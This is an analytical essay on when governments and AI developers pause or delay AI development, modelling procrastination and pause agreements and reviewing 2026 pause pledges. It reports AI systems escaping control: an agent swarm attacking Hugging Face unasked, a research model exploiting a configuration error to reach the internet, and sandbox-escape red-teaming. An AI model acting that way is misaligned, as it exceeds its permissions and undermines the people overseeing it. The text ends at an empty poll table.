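Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people alive today, and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this surprising from a philosopher known for stressing the importance of people in the far future. Extinction would prevent all of those people from living, so counting them would make a small reduction in risk worth a much longer wait. Bostrom argued in 2003 that this could justify very long delays.

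Haggstrom also objects that the calculation measures people's well-being and mostly leaves out what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their relatives but expects it to roughly cancel out, since old and young people care about each other.

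Adding up years of life also ignores how they are divided among people. By the same arithmetic, it would be better to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each, because the average would be 42 years per person instead of 40.

These objections mainly concern how long to delay AGI and how much risk to accept. They do not settle whether a pause of a given length would achieve more early or late, which depends on when safety research works best. Someone who cared mostly about future generations could accept Bostrom's reasons for a late pause and still reject speeding up development to reach the point of pausing.

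### Gan's model of a fast takeoff

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) compares pauses that start at different times. His scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, which he defines as people permanently losing control of AI. He takes both figures from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation, and describes them as judgements, not estimates.

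In the model, danger comes both from using a powerful system and from each step to a more powerful one. A pause stops only the second kind of danger. During a twelve-month pause, the developer gives safety research the computing power it used to build better systems, which makes every later system safer. Twelve months is roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

The model describes risk through the hazard, the rate at which catastrophe becomes likely in a given month. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so a 75 per cent risk corresponds to a total of 1.386. A month of pausing is worthwhile as long as

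(protection learned per month) × (hazard still ahead) > (hazard of standing still)

At the start, the left side is 0.258 and the right side only 0.002. As development continues, less danger remains to be prevented and the existing system becomes more dangerous to keep running. Gan's formula gives the following results for different starting dates:

| Pause starts in | Risk of catastrophe by the end |
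|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15% |
| Month 6 | 19% |
| Month 12 | 31% |
| Month 15 | 50% |
| Month 16.7 | 75%, the same as with no pause |

Delaying the pause adds little risk at first. Moving it from month 0 to month 1 adds half a percentage point, while moving it from month 15 to month 16 adds about 13 points. At full speed, three quarters of the risk comes in the last three months.

In this main case, the best time to pause is therefore the start. Gan also tests two assumptions that favour waiting: safety research might become three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start might no longer apply to the final systems.

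| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts in month 0 | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A long wait is best only if both changes apply. Even then, pausing nine months too early raises the final risk by just 3 points.

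A limit on monthly risk can move the best date again. If regulators allowed a hazard of at most 0.15 a month, or about a 14 per cent chance of catastrophe, only pauses starting between months 13.5 and 15.8 would meet the limit in the last case, and month 13.5 would be best. With an earlier pause, the hazard would exceed the limit near the end because too much of the knowledge gained from the pause would have faded. Under the stricter limit of 0.0492 in Gan's main scenario, no starting date works. Even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, far longer than the rival would allow.

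Gan's model also differs from Bostrom's in assuming that the existing system remains dangerous throughout the pause. In Bostrom's model, AI can cause extinction only when someone launches it, so researchers can study a finished AGI without adding to that risk. A late pause is therefore much more attractive if developers can reliably contain the system while they study it.

Month 0 in Gan's model is the point at which AI has automated software engineering, so none of his dates is necessarily today. The model does not cover a pause before month 0.

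### What customers would lose

Gan calculates how much customers would lose under a different plan, in which a developer puts all its computing power into safety research for some months and then follows its original development path. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a developer that starts a year late needs only one eighth of its computing power to follow that path, instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research or for customers.

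The plan that meets the stricter limit with the smallest loss to customers spends 7.5 months on safety research alone. Customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value of their AI services over five years, but about half the value over the first two years. More than 90 per cent of the total loss occurs in those two years. If regulators had to allow for safety research being only 0.69 times as productive as assumed, customers would lose 13 per cent of the five-year value and get no service for the first 30 months.

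These figures support the claim, at least for customers, that a pause brings losses at first and benefits later. They exclude any value that customers place on avoiding a catastrophe, whose probability falls from 75 to 8 per cent under the cheapest plan.

### When does waiting become procrastination?

If a later pause is better, waiting counts as procrastination only once the best date has arrived. Suppose that a government can pause early, when AGI is close, or at the last possible moment, and that an early pause achieves less. With β = ½, its options are worth the following:

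| | Early | Near AGI | Last chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Later benefit | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| Long-run utility | 21 | 22 | 17 |
| Value of pausing, when the time comes | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Value of planning to pause then, as seen earlier | – | 11 | 8.5 |

The time-consistent government pauses near AGI. The naive government plans to do the same, so it first waits, which is the right decision at that point. But when AGI is close, it compares 7 with 8.5 and waits again. Only this second delay is procrastination. It finally pauses at the last chance and loses 5.

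The sophisticated government knows that it would wait near AGI too, so at the start it can only choose between pausing early, worth 9, and pausing at the last chance, worth 8.5. It pauses early, just as the person in the weekend example wrote the paper on Friday night. This lowers its long-run utility by 1, and it might lose more if an early pause made people unwilling to accept another.

An observer could not tell the time-consistent government from the naive one during the first period, since both wait and both say they will pause near AGI. Their stated plans would help only if the governments had named the capability that would trigger the pause, so that others could check whether they paused once AI reached it.

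Present bias might also delay the end of a pause. Bostrom compares a government deciding when to launch AGI to a swimmer who keeps hesitating before getting into cold water. When the launch date comes, the government decides "not today" and sets a new one. Launching, like starting a pause, has immediate downsides, such as fear on the day or blame if something goes wrong, while the years of life at stake lie almost entirely in the future. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

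### Catastrophe as a random deadline

In the four-year example, the government knows when its last chance will come. A catastrophe could instead end its chance to pause without warning. If the risk is h a year, the probability that the catastrophe happens within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ:

| Yearly risk | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
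| 1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% |

A government that delays a pause for ten years at a risk of 1 per cent a year runs a total risk of 9.6 per cent, although each year adds at most one percentage point.

Suppose that the catastrophe would cost 200 and that a pause costing 10 would remove the danger for good. With β = 0.8 and δ = 1, pausing now costs the government 10. If it plans to pause next year, it faces a 1 per cent chance of losing 200 and a 99 per cent chance of paying 10, which feels like

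0.8 × (0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 10) = 9.52

The naive government faces the same comparison every year, so it keeps waiting. Over ten years, its expected loss from the catastrophe is 19.1, almost twice the pause's cost of 10. A time-consistent government would pause at once, because waiting a year and then pausing has an expected cost of 11.9. A sophisticated government would accept a delay of one year but not two.

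If the naive government knew the catastrophe would come at the end of year 10, it would pause in year 10 at the latest. With a random date, no year is clearly the last chance to pause, so it never has that reason to act. But it would pause at once if it thought the yearly risk was above about 1.3 per cent. Evidence of greater danger can therefore end the delay here, though it would not in the first three years of the earlier example, when waiting carried no risk.

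The risks in Gan's scenario are high enough that a government that counts everyone's safety would be unlikely to delay in this way. Delaying from month 0 to month 1 adds half a percentage point of risk. If we value this catastrophe as Jones values extinction, at about 120 per cent of a year's GDP for each percentage point, that month costs about 60 per cent of a year's GDP. With β = 0.8, even a naive government would delay only if the immediate cost of the pause were more than four times that amount.

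Many people think the risk is far lower than 75 per cent. If it were 5 per cent at full speed, the same calculation shows that pausing would still need an immediate cost of about 10 per cent of a year's GDP, more than the economy produces in a month, for a decision-maker to put it off. A company that bore the cost of the pause itself but counted only a small part of the safety benefit could put it off even if the immediate cost were much smaller.

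## Is a pause one task, a series of tasks, or a temptation to resist?

A pause can be one task, a series of tasks or a temptation to resist, depending on how long it lasts, what preparation it needs and whether a system is already waiting for release. The four-year pause example treated it as one task whose whole cost fell in a single year. A naive government is more likely to start a pause if the cost is spread over several years. If cheap preparation comes before an expensive halt, the government may prepare and never halt. If the choice is when to release a powerful system, a government that foresees its own impatience can release it even earlier than a naive one would.

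### Costs spread over several years

Suppose that β = ½, δ = 1 and a pause costs 12 in total.

- **If the whole cost falls in the first year,** starting now feels like 12 and starting next year feels like ½ × 12 = 6. Waiting a year gains the present self 6.
- **If the pause costs 4 a year for three years,** starting now feels like 4 + ½ × 8 = 8 and starting next year still feels like 6. Waiting gains only 2.

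The gain is 1 − β times the first year's cost, however long the pause lasts.

Suppose that each year of delay loses a benefit of 6, which the government values today at 3. A naive government puts off the lump cost forever, because waiting a year seems to save 6, which is more than 3. It starts the three-year pause at once, because waiting would save only 2. The monthly instalments described earlier had a similar effect, but the agent in that case could not stop once it had begun. A government can lift a pause, so it has to choose the pause again each year.

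If the benefits begin only after three full years, skipping the second or third year also gains 2 and loses 3, so the government continues the pause. But the yearly cost may rise, because lost growth compounds. If the third year costs 7, skipping it gains 3.5, which is more than the 3 it loses. The government then lifts the pause after two years, planning to complete it the next year. It never does, so it bears a cost of 8 and gets no benefit.

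Even an unfinished pause might reduce risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rival countries that stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. If they race instead, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent. A shared pause of one year lowers it to 27 per cent, two years to 7 per cent and three years to 2.3 per cent. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes its development. If the second country's development stays dangerous after that, even a two-year pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent. Under the first assumption, a government that stopped after two years would already have most of the benefit, so stopping early would not prove that it was present-biased.

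### Starting without finishing

Some projects have distinct stages and bring no benefit until the last one is complete. In *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) show that a naive agent may complete the first stage of such a project and never finish the rest.

Take the standing example, with β = 0.8, δ = 0.97 and a benefit of 1 a year, but split the cost of 10 into a first stage that costs 1 and a second that costs 9. The agent can complete at most one stage a year. It values its options as follows:

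| | Doing this stage now | Doing it next year |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, cost 1 | 17.11 | 16.79 |
| Second stage, cost 9 | 16.87 | 18.11 |

The agent completes the first stage at once, expecting to complete the second a year later, but then it puts the second stage off every year. Because it has already incurred the cost of the first stage, it ends up worse off than the naive agent that faced a single cost of 10 and incurred none of it.

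A naive agent completes the last stage only if it costs no more than about 3.46, the threshold for a single precaution with yearly decisions. For earlier stages the threshold is a little lower, because the benefits are further away and the agent has more costs to come. The way the total cost divides between the stages can therefore decide the outcome. Here is a project with a total cost of 6:

| Cost of each stage | What the naive agent does | Long-run utility |
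|---|---|---|
| 1, then 5 | Completes only the first stage | −1 |
| 3, then 3 | Completes both stages | 25.5 |
| 5, then 1 | Never starts | 0 |

A time-consistent agent would finish the project in all three cases. A sophisticated agent would too, perhaps after a short delay, and it never starts a project it expects to abandon. A partially naive agent can do worse than a fully naive one, because it may have enough foresight to start the project but not enough to finish it.

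Splitting a task into smaller, equal stages helps because it reduces the most costly stage, where a naive agent is most likely to stop. Two stages of 5 are still too costly for the agent in the standing example to start, but if it can split the same total cost of 10 into five stages of 2, it completes one each year. Its long-run utility is then 19.2, compared with 22.3 if it bears the whole cost at once, because the benefits start four years later.

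A naive agent that chooses its own schedule tends to leave the hard part until last. At the start, it values the three schedules in the table at 20.2, 19.8 and 19.3, so it picks the one valued at 20.2, which it will not finish. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a person with twelve hours of unpleasant work who can manage at most eight hours a day. The person plans four hours on the first day and eight on the second. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that a firm might do better to impose almost any schedule than to let its employees choose.

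### Verification first, a training halt later

Some proposals for an AI pause have stages like these. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities.

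Building an inspection system would probably cost much less than halting development. A halt might also cost more in 2035 than today. According to the introduction to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s even under the plan's slowdown. An economy that relied on AI that heavily could lose a lot if AI development halted.

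A naive government might therefore build the inspection system and then keep planning to halt training the following year. But a time-consistent government might also start with verification, since neither country can safely stop until it can check on the other. The order of the stages is therefore not itself a sign of present bias. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines both parts in one agreement, under which countries would limit the scale of AI training and track AI chips to verify compliance.

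The halt also does not have to be a single expensive stage. If the second stage in the standing example lasts five years and costs 1.8 a year instead of 9 at once, the naive agent starts and completes it. Governments could spread the cost further by lowering the permitted scale of training in steps.

As with the tarpaulin on the leaking roof, early benefits can make a government less likely to finish. Suppose inspections alone bring 0.4 of the yearly benefit of 1, perhaps because each country learns more about the other's plans. The largest burden a naive government would accept for a one-year halt then falls from 3.46 to 2.08.

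Preparations can lapse too, as inspectors leave and chip inventories go out of date. Suppose a government has to repeat the first stage unless it completes the second in the following year. If the halt costs 9, having to repeat the work otherwise is just enough to make the naive government finish, because finishing is worth 16.87 and letting the work lapse is worth 16.79. If the halt costs 12, finishing is worth 13.87 and letting the work lapse is worth 14.53. The government then lets the work lapse, rebuilds the inspection system the year after, and repeats this cycle forever. It incurs a cost of 1 every second year and never halts.

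A government could also keep looking for a better plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider a doctoral student who explores ideas for a thesis before developing one of them. In their example, exploring an idea takes 20 units of effort, developing it takes 95, and β is 0.99. The naive student explores 15 or 16 ideas on average but has only a 48 per cent chance of completing the chosen one. Commissioning another study of verification is likewise much easier than carrying out its recommendations.

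### An agreement that ends without present bias

Gan shows that a pause can break down even if nobody is present-biased. In his model, one country is six months behind the other. This follower makes 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader's advances, and the rest through its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

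Both countries then agree to pause, but either could secretly continue. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The follower takes 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, but only 5.74 months if it cheats after two years, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

The leader has to discover the cheating before the follower catches up. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if they race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if its rival finds out in time and resumes development. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay as long as

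p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which holds if p is at least 32 per cent. The less time there is to catch a cheat, the more monitoring this requires. With the monitoring costs that Gan assumes, each country has to pay about 10.3 divided by the number of months available:

| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from complying, after this cost |
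|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Enough monitoring costs no more than that only while the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months, and the catch-up time falls below this in month 18.9. After that, the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They still value a pause as they did at the start, and they could have predicted then when the agreement would fail.

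Spreading the cost more evenly across years would not solve this problem, but cheaper monitoring would help. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement possible until month 31.8, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. A verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5, because it makes complying more valuable. If a country needs two months to resume development after discovering that its rival cheated, the agreement is possible only until month 10.9.

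Present bias could shorten the agreement further. Suppose each government pays for monitoring now and multiplies all its other payoffs by β = 0.8. It then values the gain from cooperating at 1.2 instead of 1.5, so the catch-up time has to be at least 8.6 months. The agreement would then fail at about month 12.

These dates depend heavily on assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs to illustrate the model rather than estimating them. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and learned nothing from it, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the basic monitoring cost. The model also treats overtaking a paused leader as a decisive victory. In his scenario, the leader would still be the first to reach the most advanced level of AI after the pause ended, so a follower that cared only about finishing first would have less reason to cheat. The date of 18.9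 months also doesn't carry over directly to Plan A, which pauses at a much higher level of capability.

### Releasing a powerful system

A developer with a finished model faces the opposite problem from a government that must start a costly task. Releasing the model brings revenue and prestige immediately, while any harm comes later, so present bias makes the developer release too soon.

Suppose that releasing a model brings an immediate benefit of 10 and causes later harm of 12, or only 4 if the developer tests the model for a year first. With β = ½ and δ = 1, releasing now is worth 10 − ½ × 12 = 4 to the developer, and releasing next year is worth ½ × (10 − 4) = 3. The developer therefore releases the model now, although long-run utility is −2 for releasing now and 6 for waiting. This example assumes that the developer counts all the harm, including harm to other people.

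With more dates to choose from, the result also depends on foresight. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this with a second version of the cinema example. The films are the same, but now the person has no report to write. Instead, they have a coupon for one film, so the values of 3, 5, 8 and 13 are rewards. With β = ½, the two present-biased people make the following comparisons:

| Saturday | Value of going today | Value of waiting, if naive | Value of waiting, if sophisticated |
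|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6.5 (fourth film) | 2.5 (second film) |
| Second | 5 | 6.5 (fourth film) | 4 (third film) |
| Third | 8 | 6.5 (fourth film) | 6.5 (fourth film) |

A time-consistent person waits for the fourth film. The naive person also plans to, but gives in on the third Saturday. The sophisticated person knows they would give in on the third Saturday, so waiting on the second is less attractive and they would go then. Knowing this, they go on the first. Their foresight leaves them with a reward of 3, compared with the naive person's 8. In the same way, a developer that expects to release its model before testing is complete may see little reason to hold it back at all.

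Foresight can still help if a more harmful temptation lies ahead. Suppose that a developer can release a modest system now for a reward of 4, a powerful one in the second year for a reward of 13 and later harm of 15, or a safe version of the powerful one in the third year for a reward of 10. The developer can make only one release, and β = ½. A naive developer waits for the safe version, which it values at 5. But in the second year it values the dangerous release at 13 − 7.5 = 5.5 and the safe version still at 5, so it releases the dangerous system and ends up with −2. A sophisticated developer foresees this and takes the 4 now. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a case a "temptation trap".

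Developers also release many models, and this can reverse the effect of foresight. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, the rewards over three periods are 6, 11 and 21, and β is again ½. A sophisticated person who can take only one reward takes the 6. If they must take two, at most one per period, they skip the first and take the 11 and the 21, because skipping the first period forces them to take a reward in each of the other two. A naive person takes the 6, planning to wait for the 21, but then takes the 11 instead. A developer with several models to release might use a delay now to space out its later releases, but only if something prevents it from releasing two at once.

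### Which description fits which decision?

In the two cinema examples, the same films are a cost or a reward depending on whether the person has to write a report or use a coupon. For AI, two useful questions are which step would be hard to reverse and what the decision-maker gains or loses on the day they take it.

| Decision | What comes first | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a halt to training | Political opposition and falling share prices | A costly task |
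| Keeping a halt in place for another year | Another year's losses | One stage in a series |
| Releasing a finished model | Sales and prestige | A temptation |
| Cancelling a training run that has not begun | Savings | None of these |

Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, fits the temptation model especially well because the developer cannot recall the copies. A company that offers the model only through its own servers also faces a temptation to release it, but can withdraw it later. Withdrawal is then a costly task, because the company would have to give up revenue it already receives.

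A permanent pause fits the model of staged projects less well because it has no final stage. Governments would therefore have to keep choosing it for the protection it gave them each year. *A short summary of AI 2040* contrasts a complete and permanent pause with Plan A, which allows research on aligning and controlling AI to continue.

The same country may face both kinds of problem in turn. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that foresight might lead someone who is sure of eventually becoming addicted to start at once, but might help a smoker to quit. Similarly, before a country came to depend on AI, leaders who expected to give in anyway might see little reason to hold back a dangerous system. Once the country depended on AI, leaders who knew that they tended to delay might halt development sooner.

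## Does the record of AI pause proposals look like procrastination?

Only a small part of the record looks like procrastination. Most proposals for an AI pause since 2023 either had no start date or came from people who could not order a pause, so no decision-maker had a date to miss. The European Union's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI comes closest to procrastination, but it has other plausible explanations. Two leading developers halted some of their training for weeks at a time in 2026, mostly after security incidents.

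### What naive procrastination would look like

The naive government in the four-year example plans in year 1 to pause in year 2, and in year 2 it plans to pause in year 3. Someone who followed its announcements would notice three things:

- It supports a pause at a later date but declines to start one when the date arrives.
- The start date keeps moving back.
- Each time, it expects the latest delay to be the last.

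A government that does not want a pause has no reason to expect one next year, and a sophisticated government would not expect to keep its own new date. But a government might announce dates it never meant to keep, just to quiet its critics, so its budgets and internal forecasts are better evidence than its speeches of what it expects.

An observer can look for these signs only if the decision-maker has named a date or a trigger that others can check. If a company promises to stop when AI becomes "too dangerous", nobody can tell when it has to stop.

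### Proposals and pledges

| Date | Proposal or pledge | When it was to take effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter asking for a pause of at least six months | Immediately | No leading developer had paused in response |
| 2023 | Anthropic's pledge to halt if its safeguards fell short | When a model outgrew the safeguards | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
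| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No date | No agreed limit on the pace of development |
| 2026 | The AI Futures Project's Plan A | Agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 | Not yet due |
| September 2026 | Call by Anthropic's chief executive for a slowdown | One step at once, the others undated | Anthropic had taken the first step |

Refusing a pause is different from putting one off. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The developers carried on, but they had never said they wanted such a pause.

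Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models at that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers would learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

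If he is right, a time-consistent developer would also have waited from 2023 to 2026. But a procrastinator can easily explain afterwards why every earlier date was bad. The explanation is more convincing if the developer said in advance what would make it stop.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to halt if a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

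This looks like a promise that Anthropic found easy to make when a halt was distant and hard to keep as a halt came closer. But present bias alone would not make a naive agent cancel a pledge early, because such an agent gives in only when the sacrifice becomes immediate. If Anthropic thought in February that a halt was still some way off, competition explains the change better. If it thought its next model might trigger a halt, present bias could have played a part.

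Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The blogger says the company will never have to keep this pledge, because some rival will always refuse. Fudan University summarises a similar proposal, which calls for a joint pause because a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. That gives a time-consistent company good reason to insist on the condition. The condition would also suit a procrastinator, since the company never finds out whether it would have kept its word.

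The signatories of the July 2026 letter, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. They did not ask for a halt. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed the letter, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. Like the inspection system in Plan A, these tools are a first stage that requires little sacrifice, and both a naive and a time-consistent agent might begin with them.

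Plan A has definite dates, but they are far away. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen say they want to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, so that society has time to prepare. A government could endorse a pause in 2035 without giving up anything today, and present bias would not show until the date came near. The AI Futures Project has not pushed its dates back. It has since suggested that domestic regulation might start before an international agreement, which would bring some of the burden forward. Its members cannot order a pause, and Kokotajlo accepts that those who can will probably not listen.

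### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for his change of mind, both from 2026. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet.

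He published the essay on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. An executive loses little by endorsing a slowdown, so the companies' later actions are better evidence than their endorsements.

Amodei had proposed three steps. Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of development, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic only to the first step, which was the only one it could take alone and does not itself slow development. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work by late November.

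On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures might help outsiders verify a slowdown, but they do not require one.

In his second essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not want a general halt, so he is not procrastinating on one. But he would like a slower pace, so it is fair to compare what he recommends with what Anthropic does.

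One of his proposals is a compulsory wait between training a frontier model and using it to build the next. Tech Trenches reports that he wants Congress to set this at 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days. A present-biased company might well choose a short wait now and a long one later. But a company worried about losing ground to its rivals would do the same, because a law would slow those rivals too.

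### A European precaution with a date

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI are a precaution short of a pause, with immediate compliance costs and later benefits. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires companies to manage risks and ensure human oversight when they supply AI for purposes such as hiring. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

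An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It delayed the first group of duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

This case fits the first two signs of procrastination better than any of the AI pause proposals. Lawmakers approved the duties when the costs were two years away and postponed them when the costs were about to begin. However, the European Commission had a reason for the delay, which was that the technical standards describing how to comply were not ready. A time-consistent legislature might also have waited for them. Most of the compliance costs also fall on companies, so lawmakers may have been responding to lobbying rather than to their own present bias.

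The third sign depends on what the EU expected when it chose the new dates, and on whether it keeps them. Another postponement in 2027 would be harder to excuse if the standards were ready by then.

### When developers did pause

OpenAI halted training twice in 2026. The first followed the Hugging Face attack, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it lasted two weeks. The second began on 20 September, after a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

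Anthropic, which had also had security incidents, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks during the summer, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It then delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted this delay.

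| | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A research model had reached the internet | Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before training |
| Work halted | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Pretraining of the next model |
| Length | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Early benefit | Fixing flaws that let models escape | Better protection against theft of the company's models |

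OpenAI's pause brought benefits almost immediately. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building an offline environment for the work.

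The exercise also benefited other organisations. OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Corrected versions have since been released, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Immediate benefits make a pause easier for a present-biased agent to start. In an earlier example, the later benefits of a pause exceeded its later costs by 100, but a naive agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.97 kept putting it off when its immediate cost was 20. An immediate benefit of 10 would reduce the net immediate cost to 10, just below the agent's limit of about 10.7, so the agent would pause at once. An incident adds to the effect, because closing a security hole that models are already using is worth more today than next year.

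Even a naive, present-biased developer might therefore have paused when OpenAI did. The two halts are evidence that a developer will stop training despite what OpenAI calls a "real competitive cost" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). They are weaker evidence that a developer would pause when the main benefits are years away.

Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. A naive agent would be more likely to predict that one more delay or repair would solve the problem, so OpenAI's forecast does not resemble a naive agent's either.

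### Is Anthropic's delay stronger evidence?

Anthropic's November delay is a better test, since it followed no incident and much of its benefit lies in the future. The company also acted fairly quickly. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so the company had decided on it within 44 days of Amodei's first essay.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to working on safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

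The delay probably had little immediate cost, however, so present bias would hardly have discouraged it. Anthropic had not begun the training run, so the delay postponed a large expense and did not interrupt any sales. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also released new versions of two models on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning that Amodei announced the delay, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

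Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when training begins. The prospectus partly answers this, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus faces legal penalties. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, but Anthropic still decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. It has said it will extend the delay if they are not ready by January. Moving the start of training again would then lengthen the halt, so a moving date is not always a sign of procrastination.

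Six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Anthropic would need almost nine such delays to gain one year.

The best evidence against present bias is that Anthropic has held back finished models, which present bias tempts developers to release too soon. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In October 2026 he wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Both accounts come from Amodei himself, after the fact. If they are accurate, Anthropic has twice given up an immediate reward for safety.

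### Do people prefer a later pause?

Polls could help show whether voters are present-biased about a pause, but pollsters would need to ask comparable groups about the same pause with different start dates. Most have instead asked about the pace of AI or about a pause in general.

| Poll of American adults | What people said |
|---|---|
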